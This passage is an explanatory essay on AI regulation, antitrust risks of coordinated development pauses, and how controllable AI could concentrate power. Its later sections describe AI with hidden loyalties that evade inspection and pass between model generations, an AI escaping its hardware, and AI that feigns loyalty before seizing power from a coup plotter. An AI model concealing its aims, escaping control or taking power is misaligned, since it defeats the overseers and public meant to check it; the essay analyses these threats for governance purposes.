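OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It says that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and it proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as confidence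 in safety grew. Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### The critics and the money at stake

Objections began soon after Amodei's first essay, and NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* collected several in September. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, said that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. He estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, thought smaller rivals would have to sell themselves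 to a leader or go out of business. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected to a "privately coordinated" slowdown because it would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most compute, capital and distribution. The AI company Perplexity advised scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position.

Most of these critics would lose money in a freeze. Bellamy's institute, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, develops open-source AI and would be stuck six months behind. Cohere and Perplexity told NPR that a freeze would hobble their businesses. Bedoya, who spoke as a former regulator, is the exception.

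The leaders have more at stake. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in what UA.News calls the largest listing in history. Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. OpenAI had also been preparing to list, but Altman told Fortune on the day of the first essay that it would not list in 2026, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's call, and Anthropic is one of his major customers for data-centre capacity. Anthropic also helps fund NPR, as NPR disclosed in its report.

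These interests are a reason to suspect both sides, but they don't show who is right. A company that sincerely feared its own technology would ask for rules that also bind its competitors, and so would a company that wanted protection from competition. It is more useful to look at how each kind of rule would affect a developer that is behind.

### Two developers six months apart

Suppose one developer, Alpha, is six months ahead of another, Beta. Each level of capability represents one month of progress at the normal pace, and Alpha starts at level 12 and Beta at level 6. A rule then applies for twelve months, after which both return to the normal pace.

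| Rule for twelve months | Alpha's level at the end | Beta's level at the end | How long Alpha is the only one with level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 24 | 18 | 6 months |
| Freeze on everyone | 12 | 6 | 18 months |
| Half speed for everyone | 18 | 12 | 12 months |
| Cap at Alpha's starting level | 12 | 12 | 6 months |
| Half speed for the leader only | 18 | 18 | 6 months |
| Halt for the leader only | 12 | 18 | 6 months |

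The gap is six levels both before and after the freeze. But without a rule, Beta would match Alpha's present model in six months. With the freeze it would take eighteen, because Beta can't improve its model for the first twelve. So Bellamy's complaint is correct for a freeze. It would be weaker if Alpha had been pulling away, for example because its AI was speeding up its research, because the freeze would then keep Beta closer than it would otherwise have been.

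Under the cap, Beta catches up with Alpha after six months, so the complaint that a slowdown protects the leader is wrong here, at least about capability. If the cap binds only Alpha, Beta overtakes it and finishes six levels ahead.

Anthropic's delay is a small version of the last case. Six weeks would cut a six-month lead to about four and a half months. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks. Research that continues during the delay would recover some of that loss, but it is still hard to see such a delay as self-protection.

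A company that pauses alone could lose much more ground in the future than it would today. Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, imagines OpenAI pausing for a month. Today its competitors would gain about a month on it. But if a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies might do several months' worth of research in that time and keep getting better at it. A leading company that expects this has good reason to want a rule that applies to every company.

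Some proposals are freezes. Susan Rice, a former American national security adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate a stop to the training and release of new models until both can ensure that people stay in control of them, NPR reports. The hardwired pause is also close to a freeze, because Beta would lose its training chips along with everyone else.

Amodei's capability thresholds work more like a cap. A developer below the threshold could keep improving its model, and one that reached it could continue if its safety measures were good enough. The effect of his waiting period would depend on how the law was drafted. If the law compared each new model with the best in the industry, only the leader would have to wait and Beta could catch up. If it compared each model with the same developer's previous one, Beta would have to wait too. The law would then resemble the half-speed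 rule for everyone, under which Beta takes twice as long to reach Alpha's present level.

The cap would also help Chinese developers less than it appears to. A cap helps a follower only if it can get the chips and know-how to reach the limit, and Amodei wants to deny Chinese developers both. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, described the plan as a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Amodei openly wants to keep authoritarian states behind, but his plan would preserve one country's lead even if it narrowed the gaps between that country's companies.

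### Pope's cases

Quintin Pope made similar distinctions in the 2023 debate. He did not want people to assume that all regulation centralises power, so he gave cases that point in different directions:

- A pause that binds all the leading developers equally would very likely reduce centralisation, because others could catch up.
- A pause that binds only half of them would probably increase it, because the other half would pull further ahead.
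- Regulation that slows progress in hardware might reduce it, because large organisations would gain less from their greater access to compute.

His first case is a cap, or a freeze that applies only to the leaders. Bellamy fears a freeze on everyone, which this case doesn't cover, so the two men don't contradict each other. The second case depends on which half has to stop. If the two best developers pause and the next two continue, the gap closes and then reopens with different companies ahead.

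Pope offered the case about hardware only as a tentative guess, and slower chip progress could either help or hurt the companies already ahead. When chips improve quickly, the richest companies can keep buying the newest ones, and slower progress would reduce that advantage. But chips also lose value because better ones replace them. If they stopped improving, the companies that own the most would keep a valuable stock for longer, and a newcomer could no longer catch up by starting with a better generation. The result probably depends on whether newcomers can still buy chips at all. A plan that closes the factories would be much worse for them than one that only slows the chips' improvement.

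Pope also suggested that AI regulation might reduce centralisation on average across the world. Countries that are further from building dangerous AI have less reason to restrict it, and Ipsos polling found more optimism about AI in countries that are behind. Looser rules would help those countries catch up. Export controls make catching up harder, and so would a treaty that held every country to the same limits.

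He considered regulation that creates lasting inequality in who may use the best AI to be among the riskiest kinds. Since models are cheap to run, a new skill can spread widely once somebody has trained a model that has it. A cap on training still allows that spread, but a rule that reserved the best existing models for approved users would prevent it, even if every developer were free to train.

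### What a cap leaves unequal

Suppose Alpha and Beta have reached the same level under the cap, but Alpha has four times as many chips. Alpha can serve four times as many customers with an equally good model. It can also use the chips it no longer needs for training to serve still more customers or to develop better products around the model. It has had six months of extra sales, and it has learned from customers' requests where its model fails. Some customers will have built systems around Alpha's model and won't want to switch.

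These are the advantages in compute, capital and distribution that Frosst listed. A follower could not easily match Anthropic's $81.3 billion in capital, for example, whatever the limit on capability.

A leader could also use its existing models to enter other markets. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible, as a security measure, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading that day, according to Mynavi News. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but they suggest investors thought a leading developer could take business from other companies with the models it already had.

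Equal models would help customers, though, because Alpha could no longer charge extra for having the best one and Beta could compete on price and service. Bedoya's prediction that rivals would have to sell up or close therefore fits a freeze much better than a cap. The company with the best model doesn't always have the most hardware, as Anthropic's purchases from Musk show. If models were equally good, some of the industry's power would probably pass to the owners of data centres.

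### Agreements between rivals

An agreement to slow down can harm customers even if it gives every company that is behind time to catch up. For example, two companies might each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to keep their customers from switching to the other. Their market shares would stay the same whether both spent the money or neither did. If neither did, each company would keep its $10 billion, while subscribers would pay the same price for an older model.

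Companies that want to slow down, whether for safety or for profit, are each afraid to stop unless the others do. An outsider therefore can't tell from the agreement alone which purpose it serves. It would help to know where the saved money goes and what would end the slowdown.

An agreement between AI companies to slow down could violate American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most of them by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court could treat a coordinated pause this way. Even if the court did weigh benefits and harms, it might not accept safety as a benefit, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering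 association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others then pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
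- If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- If they sign a formal agreement with one another, the risk is high.

The terms that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for defecting, are also the best evidence that the companies have made a deal. Felstead adds that even a company with a good defence might not want to risk years in court and triple damages.

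The issue reached a court within three months of his article. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in the federal court for northern California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this reduces the value of a subscription. According to the complaint, most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with Amodei. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several leading developers described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

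The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. This weakens the July statement as evidence, because its signatories were asking for government action.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in his first essay, where he asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before it began work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). His remark could help the plaintiffs if OpenAI later made arrangements with its rivals, but it would help them little if he meant only that OpenAI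 would voluntarily let in outside evaluators. The day after the filing, none of the four companies had responded to the allegations, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

So far there is little sign that the companies are restricting output together. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models that autumn, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. These releases don't settle the lawsuit, because the Sherman Act covers the agreement itself, and the companies might have released even more without one. But if they do have an agreement, it isn't protecting them much from competition while they keep releasing rival models.

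Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. A company that stops because the law requires it is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei asked for roughly this in November. A statute would remove the danger of a private cartel, but the public would then have to worry about who influences the law and who can afford to comply with it.

### Licences and compulsory tests

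The argument about compliance costs dates from 2023, when OpenAI and others proposed licences for the most powerful models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, opposed this on two grounds in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023).

First, they thought governments could not enforce licensing for long. Malicious developers would not apply for a licence, and cheaper training would make them harder to police, as Barnett also argued. They gave the example of Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, which was trained on 384 chips for 60 days. At the lowest rental price they quoted, those roughly 553,000 chip-hours would have cost around $800,000. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

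Their other objection was that only a handful of companies would be able to build the best models. A flaw in one model would then affect thousands of applications. If many employers screened applicants with the same model, they might all reject the same person. The few developers would also decide what people could discuss with AI, and their licences would let them dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders.

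The two objections partly conflict, because a licence that nobody can enforce won't shut out rivals for long. They are most compatible if law-abiding small companies bear the cost of licensing while others evade it, which could well happen in the first few years.

OpenAI's position was already mixed in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. OpenAI has since argued, in *AI progress and recommendations*, that most developers and open-source models should face minimal extra regulation.

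Recent proposals focus more on testing individual models. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. He based the proposal on the regulator that certifies aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His November outline would also let the agency block training runs and internal use. For a company near the frontier, this comes close to licensing, because the agency could stop it from training its next model.

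A smaller developer would be exempt until it approached the frontier, so the requirements would first apply when it might begin to threaten the leaders. If audits, security and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.5% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but half at one that earns $100 million. Staffing could be another obstacle, because many start-ups don't have as many engineers as Anthropic is assigning to safety and related work. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to such work and is moving more than 100 others.

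This cost doesn't necessarily outweigh the benefit of the tests. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and $50 million would be a small addition for most of those that can. The big cloud companies also gained their share of the world's computing power without a federal licensing law for AI. Still, an open-source project or a university with a cheap new training method might find the tests harder to afford than the training. Public money for the tests and fees in proportion to revenue would both help.

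The leading companies could also influence the law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, complained that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also objected that Amodei had written at length about making AI trustworthy, but not about the officials who would have the power to stop it. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

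The critics gained some evidence in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws, according to UA.News. Overriding state laws would affect the distribution of power because a company could shape one federal law instead of dealing with fifty legislatures. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the law. A company that wanted only to protect itself would not ask for either. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both proposals, though he is otherwise critical of Anthropic's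 strategy.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. He argues that capture usually takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are largely wary of the industry. This is a reasonable argument about the bill, but it is less reassuring about the agency that would later set the capability thresholds, because the agency would spend years on technical questions that few people outside the leading companies could follow.

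## How controllable AI could let a few people rule without others' cooperation

The fear about AI in few hands is that its controllers could eventually do without the people whose cooperation companies and governments now need. A company that captures its regulator still needs other people to go along with it. Its engineers can resign or talk to journalists, judges can rule against it, and police can enforce the ruling. Similarly, a president who cancels an election needs soldiers to clear the streets, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the power stations going.

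The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will do what its controller intends.
2. It will be able to do the work for which rulers now need soldiers, officials and workers.
3. Only a few people will control the best AI.
4. Those few could therefore rule without anyone else's consent.

This conclusion is only about what these people could do. A lasting tyranny also requires that somebody want the power and that the courts, voters and rivals who might stop them fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and calls for an explanation of how the influence turns harmful and why the usual means of correction don't work.

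### Why optimists about control have more reason to worry

Optimists already accept that AI can be made obedient. Belrose and Pope expect it to be far more controllable than people. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) is also hopeful, but on two conditions. The great majority of the computing power that runs AI must serve responsible people, and society must do the work needed to make defence easier than attack. It treats training obedient superhuman AI as a difficult but solvable technical problem, but solving that problem would not give responsible people control of the computing power.

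*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is gloomier for the same reason. Its author thinks researchers can probably make AI follow a particular person's intentions, and so is unsure whether to keep helping them do it.

Which danger looks larger depends on how confident someone is that AI can be controlled. Suppose, using invented numbers, that uncontrollable AI would end in catastrophe 60% of the time and controllable AI would end in permanent rule by a few people 10% of the time. Someone who thinks control has a 50% chance of working should see a 30% risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI and a 5% risk of rule by a few. For someone who puts that chance at 99%, the risks are 0.6% and 9.9%. The second person is right to be less worried overall, but nearly all of their remaining worry should be about who controls the AI.

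### Pope on control and scale

In the 2023 debate, Pope himself argued that AI favours centralised power because it is easier to control than people are, and because rich organisations are better placed to build it.

He compared three ways of controlling people with their equivalents for AI:

- Prompting works through what someone sees and hears. People use offers, threats and arguments on one another. A developer controls everything an AI receives, can try many prompts without the AI knowing, and can often use the model's internal workings to find the most persuasive one. Lying to an AI or threatening it has no consequences for the developer.
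- Training works through learning. Parents, schools and governments can shape only a small part of what a person experiences, and they can't choose what the brain learns from it. A developer chooses all the data and the reward for every action, and can then test the AI in millions of situations.
- Direct intervention changes thinking as it happens. The human versions are crude, such as getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable, and the law forbids most of them. No employer may put electrodes into an employee's brain to make him more devoted to his job, but AI researchers do the equivalent to models routinely.

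Pope also expected research on controlling AI to advance much faster than research on controlling people. Researchers can restore a model to its exact original state after each experiment, try something else, and copy whatever works. Spending $50 million to make one person perfectly obedient would be a poor investment, but the same process for an AI would pay off because every copy would be obedient too.

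A commenter objected that an AI as capable as a person could look for flaws in the computers it runs on and escape. The features that let people modify an AI would also help the AI modify itself. Pope accepted that escape would count against controllability, but he didn't think it outweighed everything else. He also agreed that AI will be better than people at controlling other AI, and thought this would centralise power further. As evidence that AI would stay controllable, he said that each of OpenAI's assistant models up to GPT-4 had been more reliably aligned than the last. The commenter replied that those models were too weak to test the question, which seems right, since GPT-4 could not have escaped even if it had tried.

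His argument about wealth is that models become more capable when developers make them larger, train them for longer or give them more computation while they run, and all of this costs money. He cited OpenAI, which gave up being a pure non-profit so that it could raise enough investment. He expected a handful of large organisations to keep building the most powerful models.

If both claims are right, AI would change what money can buy. A billionaire today can hire clever people, but they are scarce, have their own opinions and may leave. Pope expected that governments, companies and rich individuals would eventually be able to "directly convert money into extremely loyal intelligence". Societies could then become more centralised than any in history, and he thought that beyond some level of centralisation they would probably never recover.

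### Surveillance and manipulation

Pope thought some of the danger needed no further progress in AI. The government of an unfree country could have AI read everyone's messages and decide whom to imprison. Because so many people carry smartphones, the government could also monitor a large share of spoken conversation. He thought GPT-4, or even a weaker model, would be good enough, and that the main obstacle was building the system to collect and process so much communication.

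A rough calculation shows how AI could replace the millions of people a government would need to monitor its population. Suppose 50 million people each write or speak 20,000 words a day within reach of a phone, for a total of a trillion words. An official who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so the government would need more than eight million readers. If AI could read a million words for 10 cents, reading them all would cost $100,000 a day, or about $37 million a year, plus the cost of recording and transcription.

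*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also finds that AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper and less labour-intensive. But it argues that AI is not the source of authoritarian practices, which existed long before it. Democracies use some of the same tools. Several American police departments, for example, have used software that tries to predict crime. One can therefore predict little about how a government will behave from its access to AI without also knowing what its laws allow and who enforces them.

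Pope's worst case for free countries was manipulation tailored to one person. An attacker would build a model that imitates how the target learns, and use it to find a series of experiences that would change the target's beliefs. The attacker would then try to arrange those experiences in the target's life. Pope doubted that any model in 2023 could imitate a person well enough, but he thought this was because nobody had designed one to do so.

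This example is much more speculative than the one about surveillance. Attackers use weaker models to develop attacks that also work on ChatGPT, but as Pope noted, unlike ChatGPT, a person keeps learning during such an attack. A person also has friends and other sources of information that the attacker doesn't control.

### Skills that are cheap to copy

Pope agreed with the writer Noah Smith that the low cost of running a trained model also spreads power. If millions of people can use an AI that does the work of a good lawyer, for example, rich organisations lose part of the advantage they get from employing scarce experts. Pope expected this to slow centralisation considerably.

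Cheap AI expertise helps people only if the model's owner lets them use it, and the owner benefits from cheap copies too. If a citizen can afford one AI lawyer and the government can afford a hundred thousand, their lawyers are equally skilled, but the government can bring far more cases. Equal access to a skill therefore protects people best when one good adviser is enough, as in understanding a contract, and less well in contests that the larger side wins.

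### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI for work that once needed many willing people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how one might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assume AI that is better than the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems, and that can operate robots that replace soldiers. They considered this far beyond the AI of the time.

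More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. They are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this protection.

Institutions could use AI that is openly loyal to one leader, even if nobody is planning a coup. For example, an army might rush to buy robots during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. As commander-in-chief, the head of state has a legitimate reason to ask for obedience. If he later gives an unlawful order, some of the robots may carry it out.

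An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army or ministry that uses it while serving someone else. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies or government AI projects are best placed to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the work of building new AI and few employees are left to notice. The hidden loyalty could then pass from one generation of models to the next. By April 2025, researchers had shown that models can conceal their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. It is unclear whether detection will keep up. Forethought worries most about a case where inspectors have weaker AI than the project they inspect.

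The remaining mechanism is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI, if each copy used computation as efficiently as a human brain. That is a large assumption, but even a million tireless expert assistants would give someone a great advantage over opponents who had none.

Caution could help give a few people exclusive access to advanced AI. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. They are unlikely ever to release AI that can design weapons, and they may restrict it even among their own staff. A chief executive or head of state could still demand access on grounds of productivity or national security, so a safety rule that keeps a dangerous ability from the public can leave it with the people most able to misuse it.

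Someone with exclusive access could attempt a coup even if the army had few AI systems of its own. They might use AI to design weapons and secretly build them in automated factories, or use it for propaganda and legal strategy while they gradually dismantled the constitution. If the army did have autonomous weapons, the person attempting the coup might hack them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyber attack is especially attractive because the attacker can take control of the weapons as well as disable them.

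### One scenario from start to finish

Forethought combines all three mechanisms in a fictional example. In 2030 the United States government brings all frontier AI development and the computing power for it into one programme, Project Prometheus, to protect national security. The government appoints a scientist, Nathan Reeves, and gives him very broad authority.

The project builds an AI that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, so he no longer has to persuade dozens of teams to do what he wants. As the project approaches superintelligence, he begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons. He consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does this, and each generation passes the loyalty to the next.

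Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but find nothing, because no one else has AI as capable as the project's. The armed forces begin to use drones, tanks and communication networks built with the project's AI. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House, and military leaders discover that they can't override him. He declares himself head of state and promises a "more rational governance structure".

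Reeves doesn't start out wanting to be a dictator, and he takes each step for a reason many people might find persuasive, such as efficiency, fear of the Pentagon or fear of war. This makes the scenario more believable than one that depends on a villain, and suggests that screening leaders for bad intentions would not be enough.

Reeves's route also requires several safeguards to fail in turn. The government has to rely on one project, the project has to dismiss most of its researchers, outsiders have to lack the means to examine its models, and the armed forces have to buy nearly everything from one source. If each failure had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had occurred, all four would happen about 6% of the time. That figure is only illustrative, and Reeves's route is one of several. Preventing any one of the failures would have stopped him, but the single decision to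 centralise AI made most of the others more likely.

### Losing bargaining power without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Hadshar described this route in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast. She also wrote 80,000 Hours' article on extreme power concentration, so a large part of this case comes from a small group of researchers who share many assumptions.

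Her argument begins with labour, which nearly everyone can offer. A ruler can imprison people, but he can't take their ability to work and use it himself, so rulers and employers have to offer them something in return. If AI can do everything of economic value more cheaply, most people will have nothing left to withhold, and a strike in an automated power station, for example, would have no effect.

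The same change strengthens people who have money. An employer today struggles to turn a fortune into a large and effective workforce, because people have particular skills, they refuse some jobs, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. An owner of AI can run more copies, although a shortage of chips would limit how many, and can use the profits to buy chips for more copies.

Governments would also have less reason to please their citizens. States that live on oil revenue often become less accountable because they don't depend on taxes from ordinary people, which political scientists call the resource curse. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might become less accountable too. Strong institutions may survive such a change, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its people to work, and AI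 that could replace them would put its institutions under much more strain.

Elections could continue throughout. In Hadshar's example for the United States, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people know and believe.

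*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) helps explain why voting might become less effective. Voting keeps a government's aims in line with the public's because a government that strays too far loses office. But a government can restrict the public, for instance by limiting free speech, and it may have better AI for doing this than the public has for resisting.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that capital, skill and labour have depended on one another throughout history, and that sufficiently capable AI and robots would end this dependence. Elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. He gives the example of the samurai, whose position in Japanese society collapsed once conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. Carvalho presents the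 AI scenario as a catastrophic possibility, not as his central forecast.

He and Hadshar disagree about how comfortable people would be, but in both accounts the public would depend on what the elite chose to give. In Hadshar's account, a citizen might be rich but unable to check or remove the people in charge.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, warns of a related danger. If society's systems increasingly diverge from human interests, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, according to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Company directors and ministers could lose control along with everyone else if they handed enough decisions to AI, so this need not leave a few people in charge.

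One objection to Hadshar's argument is that nearly everyone, including many of today's elite, would lose from extreme concentration and so has a reason to prevent it. She takes this objection seriously, but replies that events may move too quickly for institutions to respond, that people may mistake a permanent change for ordinary corruption, and that a war or mass unemployment may distract them. Rising returns on capital could also make many influential people rich enough not to resist. She still sees some hope, because AI could also help large numbers of people organise.

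The strength of Hadshar's argument depends heavily on how far automation goes. She says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving. If AI did 80% of the work that people do now, the people who did the rest might even gain bargaining power, since nothing could run without them. They would lose that power once AI could do their work too.

### Whether such rule could last

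Hadshar thinks rival powers were an important reason that past tyrannies ended. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that organised their economies differently. If AI gave one group control of the whole world, it would have no rivals to conquer or outcompete it. Even if several powers survived, they might divide the world among themselves if AI could enforce their agreement permanently, though she isn't sure that this will be technically possible.

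Forethought adds that a ruler with loyal AI could replace even his closest allies with it, leaving nobody inside the regime to overthrow him. If the coup took place in the country that led the world in AI, he might then dominate other countries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

The claim that such a regime could last "infinitely" is hard to justify. The ruler will still grow old and die, which raises the question of what an AI that obeys his intentions does next. If he has named an heir, the succession may be disputed or the heir may change course. If he has told the AI to pursue his goals forever, no living person is in control, and the regime will last only as long as the AI interprets his instructions in the same way. Nobody has evidence about how an AI would behave over centuries. There is a stronger case that such a regime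 could last much longer than past dictatorships, because AI would only have to weaken the usual causes of collapse.

### Rivals, refusals and slow adoption

The argument assumes that only a few people control the best AI, but it matters how few. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. This shows that the market is concentrated, but the figure measures sales rather than capability, and three competing companies are very different from one company.

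Forethought agrees that a coup would be harder if everyone had similar AI. Competing developers could examine one another's models, and an army could buy from more than one developer. The risk therefore depends heavily on how long the leading developer stays ahead. But some rivals would provide little protection. If China had AI as good as America's, it could stop an American dictator from conquering the world, but it would do little for American voters if their own army already obeyed him.

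Rivals may prevent permanent rule by one group while exposing everyone to the risk of war between them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that humanity could probably survive for a time with a handful of superintelligent AIs under different governments, but not indefinitely.

Another possible protection is AI that refuses unlawful orders. Soldiers and officials have often refused to carry out crimes, and Forethought considers their reluctance a crucial historical check on power. AI trained to refuse reliably could be an even better check, since nobody could frighten or bribe it.

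Designing an AI to follow the law is difficult because the law is often least clear during a coup. If a president and a legislature each claim that the other has acted illegally, the AI must decide which of them to obey. Training it to follow the supreme court would let the court seize power. If the AI uses its own judgment, a leader could use other AI to construct a legal argument that it would accept. According to Forethought, military AI systems in April 2025 did not make such judgments, and human operators were responsible for keeping them within the law.

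A developer who can easily control a model can also train such refusals out of it. The refusals therefore protect the public only if no single person can alter the model, or if others would notice the change before it mattered.

Armies and ministries might adopt AI slowly. Generals have good reasons to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, and changing a whole army takes a long time. Forethought replies that competition between countries will pressure them to hurry. It also points out that plotters would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

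That historical evidence may not apply to robots. A few battalions can carry out a coup when the rest of the army stays in its barracks, often because other soldiers expect the coup to succeed. Human soldiers might be less willing to stand aside for a small force of machines. Partial automation still makes a coup easier, but it would probably take more robots than the history of human coups suggests. Slow adoption of robots also offers little protection against someone who uses AI to win elections and weaken the courts, because that doesn't require robots.

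### If control fails during the attempt

If the optimists are wrong and AI is hard to control, the argument's first premise is false, but a coup could still happen. Forethought describes a plotter who relies on AI that only appears loyal. The coup succeeds at first, and then the AI takes power from the plotter.

A visible loss of control over AI would deter coups more than a hidden one, because few people would stake their lives on AI that openly disobeyed them. The worst case is therefore AI that seems reliable enough for a coup but isn't. Someone who thinks control is unlikely to work can still worry about coups, since plotters only have to believe they can control the AI to attempt one.

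### Whether concentrated control might turn out well

A minority view holds that a few people who could rule alone might rule well. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* estimates that if one person had secure control of an artificial superintelligence (ASI), there would be a 90% to 99% chance of a good or very good result, and a 1% to 10% chance that the person in control would be truly horrible, with terrible consequences.

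The essay argues that past rulers behaved badly mostly because they were insecure, greedy or misinformed. Kings risked death if they lost power, and their advisers flattered them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, would get honest advice and would be so wealthy that he could make everyone else rich at almost no cost to himself. The essay also argues that most people care about others at least a little, and that a secure ruler would probably become kinder over decades or centuries. Giving such AI to many people would be more dangerous, it claims, because any of them could use it to invent new weapons or build still more powerful AI. Preventing this would require constant surveillance, which would concentrate power anyway.

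A commenter compared this to saying that real dictatorship has never been tried. The commenter argued that rulers who caused great suffering for a small profit were evil, and that removing the profit would not make them good. The essay's author replied that a ruler has no reason to seek profit when a superintelligence can produce more than everyone else combined, and that even slight goodwill would then be enough.

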